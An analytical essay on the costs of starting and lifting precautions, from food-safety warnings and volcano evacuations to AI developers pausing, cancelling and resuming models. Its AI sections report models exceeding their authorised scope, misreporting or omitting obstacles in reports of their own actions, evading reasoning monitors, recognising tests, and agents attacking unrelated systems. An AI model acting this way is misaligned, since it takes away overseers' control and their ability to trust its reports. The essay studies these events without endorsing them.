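In May 2011 a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* began to kill people in northern Germany. On 26 May Hamburg's health minister, Cornelia Prüfer-Storcks, announced that the city's laboratory had found the pathogen on cucumbers from Spain, and the authorities named two Spanish companies. Five days later she said the cucumbers carried a different strain. Investigators eventually traced the outbreak to sprouts grown from Egyptian fenugreek seeds. The outbreak killed 53 people, according to the BfR, Germany's federal institute for risk assessment.

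Spanish growers lost perhaps $200 million a week, according to Food Safety News' *German Court Spanish Cucumber Grower Should Be Compensated for Being Wrongly Accused* (2015). The European Union paid €227 million to vegetable producers across Europe, as AFP reported in The Local's *Spanish sue Hamburg for E.coli cucumber warning* (2011). A quick retraction did not protect the companies that Hamburg had named. One of them, Frunet, sold nothing for weeks, and its customers hardly returned even after it was clear that the company had nothing to do with the outbreak, according to HortiDaily's *Germany to pay compensation for 2011 EHEC crisis*.

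Frunet sued Hamburg for nearly €2.3 million. FreshPlaza's *City of Hamburg sentenced to pay damages* reports that a court ruled in 2015 that the city owed Frunet compensation, and that Prüfer-Storcks, still in office four years after the warning, announced an appeal. About two years later the city settled with both companies for a mid-six-figure sum each. They could recover only the damage from being named, beyond what the scare had done to every other grower, and calculating that difference took much of the time.

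Federal officials had issued a broader warning and did better in court. The BfR and the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, had advised people not to eat raw tomatoes, cucumbers or leaf lettuce, especially in northern Germany, based on a study of what patients in Hamburg had eaten. The warning was also wrong about the source, and it stayed in force until 10 June, well after Hamburg had corrected itself. Two vegetable producers sued, and a Berlin court dismissed both claims, partly because the officials had been open about the uncertainty. The appeal court indicated in 2015 that it agreed, and the producers gave up the case.

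Both lawsuits were about the warning. Nobody sued Hamburg for retracting it, and the growers would have liked every retraction to come sooner. Customers punished the growers even after the retraction, so an official who considered only their own career would overlook most of the damage.

### The tomato warning

On 3 June 2008 the FDA warned Americans that certain tomatoes might be spreading *Salmonella* Saintpaul, which causes food poisoning, and it ended the warning on 17 July. Investigators later found hot peppers from Mexico to be the main source. The outbreak had 1,442 confirmed cases in 43 states by August, according to Food Safety News' *Federal Claims Court Health Warnings Are Not Regulatory Takings*.

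The rise in cases during the FDA's tomato warning was some evidence that the warning was mistaken. The FDA knew of several dozen cases at the start and more than 1,200 by the time it withdrew the warning. If people had stopped eating the suspect tomatoes and kept falling ill, tomatoes were probably not the cause. This was harder to see at the time, because laboratories take weeks to confirm a case and some people presumably ignored the advice. Still, when the real danger continues despite a needless precaution, the continuing harm can reveal the mistake.

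When the FDA withdrew the warning, it said that the fresh tomatoes then on sale in the United States were "not associated with the current outbreak", as quoted in Justia's *DiMare Fresh, Inc. v. United States* (2015). That would have been true whether or not the tomatoes on sale in June had been contaminated. This careful wording did little to protect the FDA from its critics. An opinion piece, HortiDaily's *Tomato growers lose millions thanks to false FDA warning*, describes 17 July as the day the agency "admitted its error". The critics complained that the warning had been wrong and had lasted for more than six weeks, but they did not object to its withdrawal.

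The tomato growers lost more than $100 million in revenue after the FDA's warning, according to Law360's *Judge Crushes Claim That FDA Warning Is Akin To A Taking*. One group argued that the government had in effect taken their property and owed them its value. Judge Wallach rejected this argument in *DiMare Fresh, Inc. v. United States* (2015). The FDA had only given out information and had not banned any tomatoes, as Harvard Law School's *Seeing Red* (2016) explains, and courts have long allowed officials the "greatest leeway" to protect public health. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place (*Dimare Fresh, Inc. v. United States*, 2016).

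A South Carolina farm that had harvested its crop during the warning sued the FDA on a different ground, negligence, over a loss of $15,036,293.95. American law protects the government from such claims when officials exercise discretion. In *Seaside Farm, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Wilkinson (2016) applied that protection and called it essential to the FDA's role in safeguarding food. The government had relied on the same rule in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Days, Hunger and colleagues, 1995) against Chilean fruit growers who wanted damages for a 1989 import ban that followed the discovery of cyanide in two grapes.

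### Two volcanoes

A volcanic alarm can last for months without anyone knowing whether it is false, because scientists can't test a volcano the way they test food. In July 1976, explosions of steam and ash began at La Soufrière, on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. On 15 August the prefect ordered about 73,000 people to leave. French officials knew well that in 1902 a volcano on neighbouring Martinique had killed nearly 30,000 people in a town that nobody had evacuated.

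Two prominent scientists argued about the evacuation in public. Claude Allègre, director of the Paris institute responsible for monitoring the volcano, supported it. Haroun Tazieff, the institute's head of volcanology, said that no magma was rising and that the evacuation was unnecessary. Tazieff was right about the eruption, which never came, and no one was killed. In November an international panel judged the danger low, and in December the authorities let the last residents go home.

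Allègre removed Tazieff as head of volcanology that autumn, kept his own job for another decade and later became France's education minister. Tazieff served in the 1980s as the junior minister responsible for natural disasters. The evacuation badly damaged the island's economy, and people in France argued for years about whether it had been justified and how long it had lasted. The return had the backing of outside experts and provoked much less dispute. Tazieff's dismissal was a penalty for contradicting his colleagues in public during the crisis. It is hard to read as a penalty for a false alarm, since he had opposed the alarm.

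The Californian case involved a much milder precaution. In May 1982, after two years of strong earthquakes and swelling ground, the US Geological Survey issued a "notice of potential volcanic hazard" for Long Valley, a volcanic basin next to the ski resort of Mammoth Lakes. This was the lowest of its three alert levels, nobody had to leave, and no eruption followed. The *Los Angeles Times* published the story before the Survey had told local officials. Tourism and house prices fell, and angry residents nicknamed the agency the "U.S. Guessing Society".

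The Survey never publicly withdrew the notice, which lapsed the following year when the agency replaced its three-level scheme with a simpler one. In that sense, the agency lifted a precaution without a visible reversal, and residents who had been furious about the notice had no reason to complain that it was gone.

Local politicians were more exposed to backlash than federal scientists. Mono County built a second road out of Mammoth Lakes, now called the Mammoth Scenic Loop, so that people could escape an eruption. Voters reportedly removed a county supervisor who had championed it. If the report is right, this is the clearest example among these cases of an official losing office over a precaution.

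### What liability adds to the expected cost

An official who issues a mistaken warning may face a lawsuit as well as criticism. In the decision model, the effect depends on what triggers the claim. Suppose growers can sue for every period of a needless restriction, and a court will eventually learn the truth whatever the official does. The restriction costs 10 per period, the danger would do harm of 100, and the official expects to pay 10 for each needless period. With one period left and no more evidence due in time, the thresholds are:

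| | Start above | Lift below |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reversal cost of 6 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Liability of 10 for a needless period | 0.182 | 0.182 |

The punishment for reversing a restriction makes officials keep it in place. This kind of liability, by contrast, makes them slower to impose a restriction and quicker to lift it, because the amount owed grows each day it remains. It could therefore offset some of their reluctance to lift restrictions.

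Liability has a different effect if lifting the restriction gives the growers their proof. It then discourages the official from reversing the decision, and the official's lawyers will advise against admitting anything. Legal caution could explain the FDA's wording in July 2008, but so could uncertainty, since investigators had not finished their work.

Whether liability is harmful also depends on how much officials care about growers. The official in the table already counts the growers' losses in full, so a lawsuit makes that official count them twice. An official who ignored those losses would issue a warning at the slightest suspicion. Making that official pay 10 for each false alarm would raise the starting threshold to 0.091, close to the sensible figure of 0.10. The argument for immunity is therefore stronger the more weight agencies already give to growers' losses.

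Courts have made governments pay very little for mistaken warnings. The American growers got nothing, and Hamburg's two settlements were tiny compared with Spanish agriculture's losses. A state can still lose if its officials accuse a specific party without sufficient grounds. In Germany's best-known case, the pasta maker Birkel won compensation from the state of Baden-Württemberg over an unjustified warning in 1985.

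A more recent German case shows how uncertain the risk can be for officials. In March 2016 inspectors found listeria, a bacterium that can kill vulnerable people, at 1,900 times the usual legal limit in a pork product from the Bavarian company Sieber. Public health scientists linked the strain to an outbreak that had sickened more than 75 people since 2012. In May, after finding lower levels in five more samples, Bavaria warned the public against all the company's ham and sausage. Sieber went bankrupt, and its administrator claimed €10.7 million from the state.

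The danger from the food company Sieber's products was real, but the parties disputed which products the warning should have covered. A Munich court found in January 2023 that Sieber had made some products safe by pasteurising them again inside their packaging, and that officials should have asked about this before warning against everything. It held the state responsible for two thirds of the damage. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil III ZR 24/23* (2024), a ruling by Germany's highest civil court, overturned that decision and sent the case back. The judges reasoned that officials had seen no sign that such products existed, and that a food company has a duty to point out its safe products itself. They also found that the officials were entitled to act on a well-founded suspicion without waiting for certainty.

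For nearly two years, German officials had reason to think that a hurried warning could cost their state millions. Afterwards they had much less reason to think so. Their own money was never at stake. Writing in a food industry journal after the Munich ruling, Ruecker (2023) complained in *Birkel 2.0* that even the worst failures of consumer protection have no personal consequences for the officials who make the decisions. Liability therefore probably influences individual officials less than the size of the sums would imply, and mainly through superiors and lawyers who want to protect the budget.

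Companies have no such protection. Fonterra had to pay Danone hundreds of times more than anything Hamburg paid, although Fonterra itself had reported the suspected danger. Regulators depend on companies for early warnings about their own products, so liability for false alarms is likely to do the most harm when it falls on companies. Protecting a ministry from lawsuits for acting on a suspicion is of limited use if the company with the suspicion doesn't report it.

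The German rulings also give officials a reason to prefer vague warnings. Hamburg named two companies and compensated them, while the federal institutes warned against three kinds of vegetable, admitted their uncertainty and compensated nobody. Admitting uncertainty is good practice and makes a warning easier to withdraw, but a warning about all cucumbers hurts many more innocent growers than one about two suppliers, and leaves each with a weaker claim to compensation.

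## Halting and resuming the release of AI models

An AI developer can test a model before anyone outside the company uses it, whereas a food company often learns of a danger only after people have eaten its product. The developer can then release the model in steps and decide at each step whether to continue, wait or stop. Developers call this staged release. OpenAI made the practice famous in 2019 with a language model called GPT-2.

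### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that GPT-2 could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

Many researchers objected immediately. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and of obstructing science by preventing others from reproducing its results. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, pointed out that every new human might also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Others thought OpenAI deserved some credit for considering misuse before publishing.

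OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. It said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also cited a survey by researchers at Cornell University, in which people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. The lack of misuse of smaller versions was weak evidence about the full model. The survey was a better argument for release, because it suggested that the full model would add little to the existing danger.

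The November release caused much less argument than the February decision. The Verge described GPT-2 in its headline as the AI that OpenAI had said was too dangerous to share, and people who had thought the fears exaggerated felt vindicated. OpenAI had announced a review at the start, so it had broken no promise, and hardly anyone seems to have accused it of inconsistency. The lasting damage was to OpenAI's reputation for judgement. Sceptics of later warnings about AI still cite GPT-2 as the harmless model that its makers thought dangerous. This incompetence cost comes from the original alarm, although the release let everyone see how harmless the model was.

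The sceptics are a little unfair, because OpenAI also wanted to practise for more dangerous models, and practice can be worthwhile even if nothing goes wrong. A better criticism is that the restriction soon stopped working. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, so people could download roughly what OpenAI was still withholding.

### Where a developer can stop

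The last step of GPT-2's release was hard to undo because OpenAI published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and could not take them back once people had copies. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, now run their leading models on servers they control, so they can withdraw one that proves dangerous.

| Step | What stopping before it prevents | Can the developer undo it? |
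|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of data | A more capable model existing at all | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |
| Use inside the company | Harm by the company's own AI agents, and faster work on the next model | Yes, apart from harm already done |
| Release to selected customers | Misuse by those customers | Yes, by closing their access |
| Release to everyone | Widespread misuse | Yes, but users will notice |
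| Publication of the weights | Misuse that nobody can monitor | No |

A developer that halts early disappoints fewer people, since nobody is using the model yet, but it also has less evidence for deciding whether to resume. Before pretraining there is no model to test, so the developer can resume only on evidence about its safeguards. If it halts just before release instead, passing test results for the model itself can be a reason to resume.

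OpenAI used several of these steps in the summer of 2026. In August it said it was pausing parts of its work on a model called Astra but would eventually release it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It had found that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. On 3 September it gave a limited set of organisations access to GPT-6 Astra and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The early access was meant to let businesses fix their own vulnerabilities first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

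Days before OpenAI's announcement in August, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Axios' headline, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), presented OpenAI's halt as a loss of nerve, much as a newspaper might present a government backing down in a crisis, so the embarrassment came from starting a precaution. The September launch drew a different complaint. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* raised the concern that the model's workings were too hard to monitor. It also quoted a 1 September post admitting an "obvious tension" between a summer of safety work and the coming launch.

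A developer can also stop without telling anyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that his company held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure about the model's safety. The public had never heard of Claude, so releasing it in March 2023 did not reverse a public commitment. The wait may still have been expensive, because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT the previous November.

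On 1 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had again quietly slowed parts of its work after Claude models took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It had paused some training environments while it added real-time monitoring, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria.

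If a company keeps a pause secret, the public can't punish it for resuming, but also can't verify that it paused. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Dropping a promise before it applies

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for developing dangerous models. The first version committed the company to pausing training or delaying release if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 a third version removed the duty to pause or delay training, according to Firstpost, which commented that the guardrails appeared to be coming off. Attack of the Fanboy instead described the abandoned commitment as a promise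 not to release models without preparing adequate safeguards first.

Under the new version, Anthropic says it will delay development if it thinks it is leading the AI race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to publish more about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. The old rule required a company with inadequate safeguards to stop regardless of what its rivals did, whereas a company that thinks it is in second place now never has to stop. If two companies are nearly level, each can sincerely believe that the other is ahead.

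Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as the reason, saying that stopping training wouldn't help anyone and that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". He may be right, but this differs from the reasons that removed the penalty in the experiments on presidents, who had learned something new about whether the policy was wise. Kaplan did not say that the models had turned out to be safer than Anthropic had feared.

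Anthropic had not announced any pause under the old rule. A company that expects to reach a danger threshold has a reason to drop its promise to pause early. If it waits until the rule applies, people will complain about the broken promise and the dangerous model at the same time. Observers who understand this may take a company's decision to delete a safety rule as a sign that it expects the rule would soon have restricted it.

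It is hard to tell how much the revision hurt Anthropic. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that one critic told Axios the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. But Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon around that time, and its app topped Apple's download charts in the following days. The new users would have hidden any departures over the safety policy.

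Later in the year, Anthropic's relations with safety advocates became much worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, declared it not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The protesters' main complaint was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build more capable successors, so it is difficult to blame the breach on the February revision, although the revision probably contributed.

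### A cancelled model and its successor

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, the following month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Both behaviours matter most in a model that works with little supervision (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*).

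OpenAI had made staying within scope a selling point only weeks earlier. That summer, a swarm of its AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version. OpenAI reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the new model never did. Jain may or may not have been referring to the same test, but OpenAI had given the public a standard for judging its next model, and releasing one that did worse would have been awkward.

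OpenAI planned to investigate the failures of GPT-6.1 Astra, strengthen its monitoring and use the same base model for further research, according to Davis (2026), who summarised a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI did not promise to repair GPT-6.1 Astra. On 26 October it published safety results for another model in the same series in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation.

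| Model | Alignment results compared with the predecessor or GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse at staying within authorised scope and at reporting its actions | Cancelled in September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Similar on most tests, but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work | Released in November |

Releasing a successor let OpenAI avoid publicly reversing its decision. GPT-6.1 Astra remains cancelled, so OpenAI never had to say that the tests had been wrong or that the danger had passed. A carmaker does much the same when it recalls a car and later sells a corrected one. The comparison holds only if the new model corrects the fault, and the results on that are mixed.

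The results for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the system card's highlights in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. They suggest that the problem with scope had largely gone. The problem with honest reporting may have survived in a milder form, though leaving out an obstacle isn't the same as misreporting an action. The scores of both models on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra failed would be the most useful evidence, because a comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't show how much of the fault OpenAI removed.

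A successor model may also pass a developer's tests by luck. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of doing so, a developer who tests three unsafe models in turn and releases the first that passes has a 49% chance of releasing one of them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI kept trying until it got a good result, but a pass is weaker evidence of safety after an earlier failure unless the developer can say what it changed. It is also weaker evidence if models can tell when they are being tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did.

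Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, credited OpenAI with admitting that the new model had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. His criticism was about danger, as he thought similar scores meant the company was losing ground because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. He also objected that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some monitoring of its reasoning.

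Developers should be more willing to cancel a model if they know they can release a successor in its place. They wouldn't expect to have to defend a change of mind, so the penalty for reversing the decision is close to zero. But the public learns less. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra after all, people could have asked what made it safe enough, and if it had then behaved well, they would have learned that the September alarm was excessive.

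Developers may be able to withhold some models without ever needing a successor to justify it. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that seemed more powerful than its top model, Mythos. The company had no plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Customers were not expecting the model, so Anthropic did not have to cancel anything.

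### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a halt at the earliest step, the pretraining of its next model. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and how well the model follows people's intentions and values (its alignment). He said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

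Nolan's headline said that Anthropic had paused the release of its next model, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) said that it had delayed training. The passage of the essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supports ABC News' account. Starting training later will probably delay the release too, but Anthropic did not withdraw or hold back any existing model.

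Anthropic also said it could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. As of 3 December, it still planned to begin pretraining in January, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The delay has not ended, so people have only reacted to its start, and how they will react when it ends is not yet known.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. This is some comfort to a company that fears investors will punish caution, but it's weak evidence that investors rewarded it. The shares had been trading for less than a month, and new shares often move a lot. Rumours had also circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The essay announced several other things too, including the transfer of more than 100 additional employees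 to safety and security work. Even an event study couldn't separate the delay's effect on the share price from that of the other news.

If investors did like the delay, they might have thought that only a company well ahead of its rivals could risk one. That would be the opposite of what Chen and colleagues thought investors inferred from an early product recall. Or investors might have valued protection against a disaster that could ruin the company. In the first case, a longer delay could impress them even more, at least until a rival caught up. In the second, they would care what Anthropic did with the time.

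The share price may also be a poor measure of any penalty for lifting the delay in January, because investors already expect the company to lift it. Suppose they think a January start is 80% likely and an extension would reduce the company's value by 5%. The price then already includes an expected loss of 1%. Starting in January would raise it by about 1%, and an extension would lower it by about 4%. Investors would seem to reward lifting the delay and punish extending it, even if none of them cared about consistency.

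Safety advocates were less impressed than the market. Amodei had proposed a law that would stop companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day version. Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and he likened Amodei's plan to slowing down to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculated that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, waiting 14 days each time would delay that AI by only 84 days.

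One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time on later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be a serious deception and that somebody inside the company would probably expose it. A third noted that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work. These are guesses, but the first reader's question matters because if the gap was already in the schedule, Anthropic gave up nothing by pausing, and ending the pause will look routine.

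Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But in his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Six weeks is about 12% of one year and 6% of two. Much of his disagreement with his critics is about whether to measure the delay against the lead, which shows how much Anthropic gives up, or against the time needed for safety work, which shows how much the delay is likely to achieve.

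### Which audiences would punish what

Several groups, rather than a single electorate, can hurt an AI company. They can do so in different ways, and they don't all want the same thing. The table's middle column lists what people have done so far, and the last column is a prediction.

| Audience | Reactions so far | What they seem most likely to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after it announced its delay | Prolonging a halt while rivals gain ground |
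| Users | No clear reaction to any of these halts | Starting or prolonging a halt, by moving to a rival |
| Staff | More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked for a slower pace | Ending a halt before the safety work is done |
| Safety advocates | Called Anthropic's steps too small | Ending a halt, or starting a token one |
| Governments | The White House backed outside evaluators inside AI companies | Ending a halt if harm follows, or prolonging one if China catches up |
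| Rivals | Anthropic insisted in August that it did not need to slow down | Prolonging a halt, by taking customers |

Safety advocates would probably object most loudly if Anthropic started pretraining in January with little to show for the delay. But most of them, like Public Citizen with Lotronex, would have objected even without the delay, so their anger would be poor evidence of an audience cost. A better test would be whether people who had no strong view in November turned against the company in January.

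Staff may be the most powerful of the groups that want halts to last. The July statement asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Jain signed it, as did Amodei and Kaplan, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Two months later, she explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Critics accused the signatories of virtue signalling and of asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop by itself. When a company's leaders sign such a letter, employees can quote it back at them if the company later ends a halt too soon.

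Employees can also leave, and skilled ones are hard to replace. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this, but if he is right, a company that ends a halt for bad reasons risks losing recruits to a rival with a better record, and one that keeps a promise to halt may gain them.

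Users probably do the least to prevent a halt from being lifted too early, because they get a better model when it ends and most of them bear only a small share of any harm. Airline passengers also stood to gain from flights resuming in April 2010, but they would have been the ones in danger if they had flown through volcanic ash. An AI model that can attack computer networks may harm people who have never used it.

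### What competition adds to the cost of waiting

The April 2010 closure grounded all airlines at once, so none lost passengers to a competitor willing to fly. An AI company that halts alone may lose customers and its technical lead. Its halt may also achieve less, because a rival can release something equally dangerous, as the two Brown graduates showed on a small scale in 2019.

A company that halts alone loses business and prevents less of the harm, because its rivals carry on. Both effects raise the probability of danger at which it would stop. In the simple threshold model, a restriction that costs 10 and prevents a harm of 100 is worthwhile above a 10% chance of danger. If halting alone loses the company another 8 in business and prevents only 30 of the harm, it will halt only above a 60% chance. Competition can easily matter more than fear of having to change course, since a reversal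 cost of 6 in the original example raised the starting threshold only from 10% to about 15%.

Competition and fear of reversal both discourage a company from halting. Once a halt has begun, competition pushes the company to end it, while fear of reversal pushes the company to continue it. If no more evidence is due in time, the company in the example would resume as soon as the chance of danger fell below 60%. The public doesn't care which company gets the business, so for the public, a halt by one company alone is worth continuing until the chance of danger falls to 33%. A reversal cost of 8 would make the company wait that long.

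This argument for punishing reversals is better than any that applies to volcanoes. But if the truth were due to emerge after one period, the same penalty of 8 would raise the company's threshold for starting a halt from 60% to about 68%, so a company already reluctant to halt would do so even less often.

Amodei proposes that AI developers slow down together. He argues that this would give them time for safety work without companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead, though he notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. He considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

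One of StanislavKrym's readers used a numerical example to argue against Anthropic stopping alone. The example assumes an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and 60% if someone else does. If Anthropic has a 50% chance of getting there first, carrying on gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, and stopping reduces it to 60%. The argument depends on Anthropic being the safer company. If OpenAI's leaders believe the same about their own company, both companies will carry on for the same reason, and at least one will be wrong about being safer.

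Häggström rejects this reasoning. He thinks people who are on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. He also hopes that a company that stopped would influence others by drawing attention to the danger. The reader's calculation leaves out this effect because it holds the 60% fixed. If the shock of Anthropic stopping led governments to act, and this raised the figure above 70%, stopping unilaterally would be the better choice.

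## Making a precaution easier to lift

An AI company that halts alone will lose business to its rivals however it words the announcement, but the penalty for resuming depends partly on what it said when it stopped. Companies and officials can try to lower that penalty at the start by calling a precaution provisional, publishing the conditions for lifting it, setting an expiry date or letting somebody else decide. Later, they can publish their evidence and lift the precaution in steps. Most of these measures also make it easier to lift a precaution for bad reasons.

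### Calling the decision provisional

If an official grounds aircraft "while we find out how dangerous the ash is", reopening the airspace breaks no promise. The official has also not claimed to know that the ash is dangerous, so their reputation for judgement should suffer less if it turns out to be harmless.

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), 328 British adults read a government announcement about a new COVID-19 vaccine. One group read that the vaccine was 60% effective. The other read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Both groups then learned that, according to the best research, the figure was closer to 40%. They had trusted the government's representative equally at first. Trust then fell in both groups, but it fell further in the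 group given the single figure, which ended up about a third of a standard deviation lower.

Some of that gap may be because the confident representative was also more wrong. The new figure was 20 points below the confident estimate but only 10 below the bottom of the range.

Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan (2022), in *Randomized controlled trial*, gave 596 Americans invented health advice and then reversed it. Participants first read that people did not need to disinfect their mobile phones every day. Half also read that the study behind this advice had tested only landline phones. Participants then read that new tests had led officials to recommend daily cleaning.

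| Already likely to clean their phone daily? | Would follow the new advice, if they had read about the weakness | Would follow it, if they had not |
|---|---|---|
| No | 67% | 55% |
| Yes | 82% | 93% |

The drop in the second row could be due to chance. Since about three quarters of participants were in the first row, admitting the weakness raised overall acceptance of the new advice from about 65% to 71%. But it also lowered the odds that people would accept the original advice by 37%. These officials were adding a precaution, which is only loosely comparable to lifting one.

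Provisional wording can therefore weaken a precaution while it is in force. This matters most when people can choose whether to comply. Shoppers can ignore a tentative warning about tomatoes, but an airline has to stay out of closed airspace however unsure the minister sounded. In one of the trials in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, people who read that the evidence for wearing eye protection against COVID-19 was poor trusted it less, and were less inclined to wear eye protection, than people who read that it was good. Officials can't honestly avoid this effect by describing poor evidence as good.

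*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of this research, reports that a remark such as "there is some uncertainty around this estimate" can cause more distrust than a numerical range. The review also describes a Canadian study about a fictitious micro-organism in tap water, in which participants trusted the government slightly more when it called the organism a potential risk and recommended precautions.

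Research on hypocrisy conflicts on whether officials should avoid sounding certain. Kellogg Insight's *Surprising role of surprise in hypocrisy* reports that people seem more hypocritical when they contradict a view they had held with certainty. *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?*, an article from SPSP, a society of psychologists, reports that making the change less surprising reduces the impression of hypocrisy but doesn't remove it. Yet *When hypocrisy is rewarded* (2021) found that people gave more trust and political support to someone who said lying was never acceptable and then lied than to someone who said it was sometimes acceptable and behaved accordingly. That study covered only statements about honesty. If the same is true of safety, an official who makes an absolute promise may benefit from it even after breaking it.

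### Conditions and expiry dates

When officials announce a restriction, they can publish the condition for lifting it, for example that flights will resume once engineers have inspected 20 test aircraft and found no engine damage. This is more informative than calling the restriction provisional, which doesn't tell anyone when it should end. Once the condition is met, officials can lift the ban as they said they would.

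*From perception to action in public health emergencies* similarly advises health authorities to specify what new evidence would change a recommendation and what people should do differently if it arrives. This advice comes from a theoretical framework, not from a test of publishing such conditions in advance. In the nearest experimental evidence, presidents who cited new information did not clearly lose support for changing course, but they had not said beforehand what information they were waiting for.

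A condition for lifting a precaution fails when the danger ends in a way the condition doesn't cover. Suppose a published rule keeps the airspace closed until engineers have finished their work, but the ash blows out to sea first. Flying is now safe, but reopening the airspace would break the rule. A limit on ash density would have covered this case, but the authorities had no agreed limit when they closed the airspace in April 2010. An official who doesn't yet understand a danger may be unable to write a good condition for ending the precaution against it.

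A restriction with an expiry date ends unless someone decides to continue it. In the simple model, a restriction costs 10 in its last period and prevents a harm of 100 if the danger is real. An official with a reversal cost of 6 lifts it only if the chance of danger is below 4%. If nobody blames the official for letting the restriction expire, the threshold returns to the sensible 10%.

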